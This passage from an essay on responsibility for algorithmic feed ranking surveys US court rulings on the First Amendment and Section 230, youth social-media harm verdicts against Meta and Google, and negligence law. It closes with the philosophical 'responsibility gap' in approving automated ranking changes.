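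Limits are harder to set for effects on society. An experiment can detect that a feed changes its readers' political priorities, as the experiment on X did, but people disagree about whether a given shift is harmful. Experiments that compare users also can't detect harm that reaches everyone. For these risks, a regulator may have to act on weaker evidence, such as reports from publishers and political parties about the posts they now feel obliged to write.

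Knowing a system's effect is also not always enough to choose a remedy. Bekavac and Mayer observe that studies of a system's outputs can show how it behaves but not why. For example, Twitter measured the political tilt of its ranking, but without knowing the cause it could not say which part to change. The Commission could order a platform to try several changes and keep the one that reduces the harm, as engineers do when they tune for other goals. This would reduce the harm without explaining it, and each attempt would be another experiment on the platform's users.

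## American courts: who answers for an automated ranking

The United States has no federal law like the Digital Services Act, so disputes about ranking usually reach its courts through two older laws. The First Amendment to the Constitution protects speech, including the speech of companies, from government interference. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 stops people from suing an online service as the publisher of what somebody else posted. Platforms rely on the First Amendment when a state tries to regulate their feeds, and on Section 230 when an injured person sues. In either case, judges may have to decide whether a ranking that no person chose is the company's own act.

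### Feeds as protected speech

In *Moody v. NetChoice*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2024) considered Texas and Florida laws that limited how large platforms could moderate posts. The Texas law barred them from removing, demoting or labelling a post because of its viewpoint. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had considered only feeds like Facebook's and not other services the laws might cover, such as direct messages. But it also said Texas would probably lose over the main feeds, because selecting and arranging other people's speech is protected expression, as when an editor picks opinion pieces or organisers decide who may march in a parade. Facebook and YouTube do the same when they apply their written standards on matters such as hate speech. They keep this protection even if they accept nearly every post.

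This reasoning depends on people having made judgements about content. In a footnote, the majority said it was not dealing with feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online".

Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the majority but wrote separately about how automation might weaken the connection to a human choice. If people decide to remove posts that promote a certain candidate and write an algorithm to find them, the algorithm only carries out their choice, which the First Amendment protects. She thought the answer might differ for an algorithm that shows each user whatever it predicts they will like. She also asked, without answering, whether a human being has made an expressive choice when owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and the tool uses a language model to determine what is hateful.

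X's published code comes close to her last example, because it relies on Grok to determine what counts as spam. Automatically tuned weights are harder to classify. In 2018 Facebook's staff gave some comments 30 points because the company said it wanted more conversation. That looks like an editorial judgement, although the formula counted only what users did. Suppose a program had instead arrived at 30 by testing which value brought people back most often. The feed would have been identical, but the only human judgement behind it would have been that frequent visits are good. If judges protected one feed more than the other, a company's constitutional rights would depend on its records of how it set the weights.

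### Recommendations and immunity

In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, used the reasoning in *Moody* against a platform. According to the complaint, ten-year-old Nylah Anderson died after copying a "Blackout Challenge" video, which encouraged viewers to choke themselves until they passed out. TikTok's algorithm had put the video in her For You feed. Her mother sued. A lower court dismissed the case under Section 230, but the Third Circuit revived the claims about the recommendation. It reasoned that if curating a feed is a platform's own speech under the First Amendment, it is also the platform's own speech under Section 230, which protects platforms only from liability for information that someone else provided.

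TikTok had conceded that the complaint described an algorithm like those in *Moody*, so the judges did not have to rule on feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. They also left open whether TikTok would have been immune if Nylah had found the video by searching for it.

Judge Matey, who agreed with only part of the outcome, focused instead on what TikTok knew. He read Section 230 as protecting a platform from liability for hosting a dangerous video, but not for knowingly recommending it. The complaint alleged that TikTok kept recommending the challenge to children after several had died. His test suits automated systems better than the majority's does, because a judge can apply it without deciding whether a ranking expresses anything.

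In February 2025 the Fourth Circuit reached the opposite conclusion in *M.P. v. Meta Platforms Inc*. The plaintiff's father was one of the nine people Dylann Roof murdered at a Charleston church in 2015. She alleged that Facebook had designed its algorithm to maximise engagement, and that the algorithm had shown Roof racist material that radicalised him. The majority held that Section 230 barred her claims because sorting and arranging content is part of publishing. It compared Facebook to newspaper editors, who put the stories they expect to sell papers at the top of the front page, and reasoned that using an algorithm does not change the nature of the act. Judge Rushing agreed about the feed but argued in a partial dissent that Facebook is speaking for itself, and can be liable, when it recommends joining a group.

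The two courts disagreed about immunity, but neither excused the company on the ground that software had made the selection. The Third Circuit treated the recommendation as TikTok's own speech, and the Fourth Circuit treated the ranking as Facebook's own editing.

A divided New York appeals court later held in *Patterson v. Meta Platforms* that both Section 230 and the First Amendment protected the platforms, according to Cahill's *N.Y. Appellate Court Holds That Section 230 and First Amendment Protect* (2025). The table also includes a 2026 California ruling, *Meta v. Bonta*, in which a judge treated certain feeds as neither speech nor editing.

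| Case | Is the ranking the platform's own expression? | Does Section 230 block the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| *Moody* (2024) | Yes, if content standards shape it; open if it follows only behaviour | Not at issue |
| *Anderson* (2024) | Yes | No |
| *M.P.* (2025) | Not decided | Yes |
| *Patterson* (2025) | Yes | Yes |
| *Bonta* (2026) | No, for minors' personalised feeds | Not addressed |

A company that claims its ranking as speech may have to answer for the results, but it may lose its constitutional protection if it describes the ranking as the work of a neutral machine. The Federalist Society's *Let the Algorithm Speak?* describes First Amendment protection and Section 230 immunity as inversely related after *Anderson*. The Third Circuit quoted Justice Clarence Thomas's complaint that platforms claim full responsibility for their sites when doing so gives them rights, but disclaim it when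 it could make them liable.

The history of Section 230 supports the companies more than this complaint suggests. In 1995 a New York court held that the online service Prodigy could be liable as a publisher for its users' messages, partly because it screened and edited them. Congress passed Section 230 in response. A platform can therefore argue, without contradicting itself, that its ranking is a form of editing, that the Constitution protects editing, and that Congress chose to protect editors of other people's posts from lawsuits.

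*Bonkers Opinion Repeals Section 230 In the Third Circuit* (Goldman, 2024) rejects *Anderson* outright. *In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning* (McBrien, 2024) supports the result but argues that the judges reached it the wrong way.

### The feed as a mirror

A California law, SB 976, directly raises the question that *Moody* left open. It bars platforms from giving minors personalised feeds based on their past behaviour unless a parent consents. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, refused to block that part of the law. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice’s Attack on California’s Addictive Feed Regulation* explains that NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, had not shown how the rule burdened its members' expression.

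Meta, Google and TikTok then brought their own challenges, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California denied their motions for a preliminary injunction (*Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026). Judge Edward Davila found that the companies "are not making any decisions" about what is interesting, because they rely on models that predict what will keep each user engaged. *Google, TikTok, Meta lose bid to block California 'addictive feed' law* (Swift, 2026) reports that he compared the feed to a mirror that shows users their own perceived interests.

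The comparison leaves out the choices that go into a ranking formula, such as how much weight to give viewing time relative to a user's explicit requests. Two companies with identical records of the same teenager would produce different feeds if one rewarded minutes watched and the other rewarded videos the teenager later called worthwhile. Both feeds would reflect the teenager's behaviour, but each company would have decided which behaviour counted. The judge's conclusion could still be right, because rewarding viewing time may be a commercial choice that conveys no message.

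Calvert (2026) criticised the ruling in *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights* as harmful to both platforms' rights and minors' ability to find lawful content efficiently. The companies have appealed. Meanwhile, the judge has refused to suspend the rules on personalised feeds, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026).

In *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects a feed that only reflects its users to keep at least its immunity under Section 230. Companies can't yet count on this, because the judge did not rule on Section 230. If the judge's view prevails, a platform that wants constitutional protection will have a reason to keep written content standards in its ranking and to record how people chose them. X went the other way in its redesign and removed most hand-written rules.

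### Design features on trial

Many plaintiffs now try to avoid Section 230 by suing over features that work the same way whatever people post. In Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman known in court as Kaley, or KGM, said she became addicted to social media as a child and that it worsened her mental health problems. The Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that her lawyers focused on design features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. In March 2026 a jury found that negligence by Meta and Google's YouTube was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages.

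Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused a new trial in June. In her view, Section 230 does not address the companies' design choices, and she noted that jurors were repeatedly told not to consider content. According to CNA's *Google and Meta denied new trial in youth social media addiction case*, she found "substantial evidence" that Instagram's design had harmed the plaintiff regardless of its content. Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, and Google said it would also appeal. Meta maintains that teenagers' mental health is too complex to link to a single app.

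The verdict is weak evidence of how a court would treat ranking. Legal Reader's *Judge Refuses New Trial for Meta, Google Case* lists recommendations, notifications and endless scrolling among the features at issue, but the reported findings do not separate their effects. Infinite scroll is also much easier to judge without considering content, because it works the same way whatever the page shows, while a ranking system chooses what to show. The Fourth Circuit held that M.P. could not show Facebook's algorithm to be dangerous without also showing that it favoured one type of content. A plaintiff might avoid this by attacking an objective that ignores content, such as maximising the minutes that children spend on the app after midnight.

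New Mexico argued in court that Meta had presented its services to the public as safer than they were, despite knowing about risks of sexual exploitation and harm to young users' mental health. The state relied on internal documents and on testimony from former employees and experts. On 24 March 2026, a jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law. ConsumerAffairs' *New Mexico court victory puts Meta under mounting legal pressure* reports that jurors applied the maximum penalty of $5,000 to each of 75,000 violations, for a total of $375 million. The state had asked for about $2 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *As L.A. jury deliberates, another social media lawsuit ends* (2026).

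This kind of claim is well suited to systems that nobody can explain. The state had to compare what Meta knew with what it said, but did not have to show why a model recommended anything.

In a second phase without a jury, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled in August that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, a legal category that traditionally covers conduct such as blocking roads or polluting rivers. Reuters' *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico* reports that he compared the harm to factory pollution that spreads beyond the factory. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million, including $420 million for treatment. Meta must also limit teenagers' monthly use, restrict notifications and, according to KANW's *New Mexico judge orders Meta to pay $567M* (2026), report on its compliance twice a year for five years. The company said it would appeal both decisions, which total $942 million.

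The judge did not order Meta to change its algorithm, infinite scroll or autoplay. *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (KANW, 2026) reports that he repeatedly cited Section 230 and the First Amendment as reasons he could not. Yet according to Crowell & Moring, the same ruling found that Section 230 does not protect Meta's design, algorithms and engagement features. Both accounts could be accurate if he thought Meta had to pay for the harm its design had caused but a court could not tell it how to rank posts in future. European regulators can demand such changes under the DSA.

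In October, a judge ordered Meta to pay New Mexico a larger award, $25 billion, after a jury found that the company had deceived Facebook users about privacy and content moderation (AP's *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026)).

More than 3,300 cases are still pending in California's state courts and another 2,400 in federal court, according to Legal Reader. On 10 August the Ninth Circuit ruled that Meta could not appeal over Section 230 until the federal case had finished, but it did not decide whether Section 230 made the company immune (EPIC, *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses*, 2026). The trial in a case brought by the states was due to start that week (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Celebrates Yet Another Court Order*, 2026).

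### Foreseeing a harm that nobody can explain

Negligence means failing to take reasonable care, and a company is normally liable only for harm it could have foreseen. The Fourth Circuit applied South Carolina's version of this rule in *M.P.* A plaintiff must show that the injury would not have happened without the defendant's negligence and was a natural and probable consequence of it. The judges held that the claim would fail on this ground even without Section 230, because the plaintiff had not alleged how much time Roof spent on Facebook or how its feed had led to the murders.

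A company can foresee a harm without understanding its mechanism. Suppose a platform tests a new ranking on a million teenagers and keeps another million on the old one. In a survey of everyone in the test, 20,000 in the old group and 23,000 in the new one report serious loss of sleep. The difference is far too large to be chance. The engineers may not know whether the videos have become more exciting, more upsetting or longer. They can still predict that launching the new ranking will cause thousands of teenagers to lose sleep, and they can prevent this by keeping the old one.

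American judges sometimes assess reasonable care with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A defendant is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. In the sleep example, P is 0.003 for each teenager. If the loss comes to $500 and keeping the old version costs the platform $1 per teenager, P × L is $1.50, so launching the new version would be negligent. The formula has no term for why the harm occurs. An explanation would still help the company, because it might reveal a cheaper precaution than giving up the whole change.

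The same test would be much less useful to an individual plaintiff. Of the 23,000 teenagers in the new group who lost sleep, about 20,000 would probably have lost it anyway. If the change only added cases and prevented none, the chance that it caused any particular teenager's sleep loss is 3,000 in 23,000, or 13 per cent. Civil courts generally ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, and the test alone would meet that standard only if the new group had more than 40,000 cases. A plaintiff therefore needs evidence about her own life, which Kaley offered and M.P. did not. A state that sues over harm to the public can rely on the 3,000 extra cases without identifying which teenagers they were.

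Frequent automated changes make an individual's case even harder. A plaintiff who used Instagram for five years saw the output of thousands of model versions, and the company may not be able to determine which one ranked her feed on a given night. Infinite scroll stayed the same throughout, which gives lawyers another reason to target it instead of the ranking.

Some harms are also hard to foresee because nobody has looked for them. A rule based only on what a company knew, like Judge Matey's, could punish a platform that studies its effects and spare one that does not. Negligence law reduces this problem because it also covers harms that a reasonable company would have discovered. If a company lets software launch hundreds of experiments, a court could find that reasonable care includes measuring users' sleep or distress in at least some of them.

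Courts can examine what a company knew only if a case gets far enough for the plaintiff to demand documents. When M.P.'s lawyers asked the Supreme Court to hear her case, they argued in *MP v Meta Petition Reply* (2025) that most federal appeals courts treat Section 230 as an immunity from such demands, so the public never learns what the companies knew. The New Mexico case did reach trial, where the state could put Meta's internal documents before a jury.

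### The person who approves the change

The company pays the damages, but philosophers have also asked whether any person is to blame when a learning system causes harm. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that such machines create a "responsibility gap". People are traditionally held responsible for a machine because they can predict and control what it does. If a machine changes its own rules as it learns, its makers and operators can no longer do so, and he concluded that it would be unjust to hold them responsible. Society would then have to give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

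Matthias's argument applies in part to an engineer who reviews an agent's work from its metrics, as engineers do at the end of YouTube's process. Suppose she sees that a new reward term has raised long-term viewing by 0.05 per cent and that every guardrail metric is within its limit. She approves it, and a year later researchers find that it has been keeping teenagers awake. She did not write the term and had no figures on sleep, and the engineer who supplied the original research idea did not know of the term. Neither could have predicted this particular harm. But the responsibility gap is narrower than in Matthias's account, because the agent's change was in readable code and did not affect the wider public until she approved it.

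Critics of Matthias reply that people are still responsible for deploying a system, monitoring it and failing to stop it. On this view, the reviewer is responsible for approving a change for millions of viewers without asking how it would affect children. She could have requested a longer test or a measure of late-night use. She would be more responsible if she later received complaints about sleep and left the change running. This argument closes most of the responsibility gap for harms that somebody could have measured. It is less convincing for harms that no available test would detect, unless deploying a system with such effects is itself careless.

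Madeleine Clare Elish warns of a different mistake, which is blaming the nearest human operator for an automated system's failure when that person had little control over it. She calls this a "moral crumple zone" because the operator takes the blame and protects the system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The reviewer is in this position. Hers is the only name on the approval, but her managers decided how many experiments the agents would run and how long she could spend on each, and executives chose viewing as the measure of success.

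Her share of the blame should therefore depend on what information, time and authority she had. If she could see figures on late-night use and ignored them, she deserves much of it. If the company never collected those figures, or would have overruled her, the people who designed the review deserve most of it. American law discourages companies from shifting the cost to her, because an employer is generally liable for what employees do negligently in the course of their work. But the law doesn't stop a company from dismissing her and leaving the review process as it was. An approval record that listed which effects nobody had measured, and who had decided not to measure them, would make that harder.
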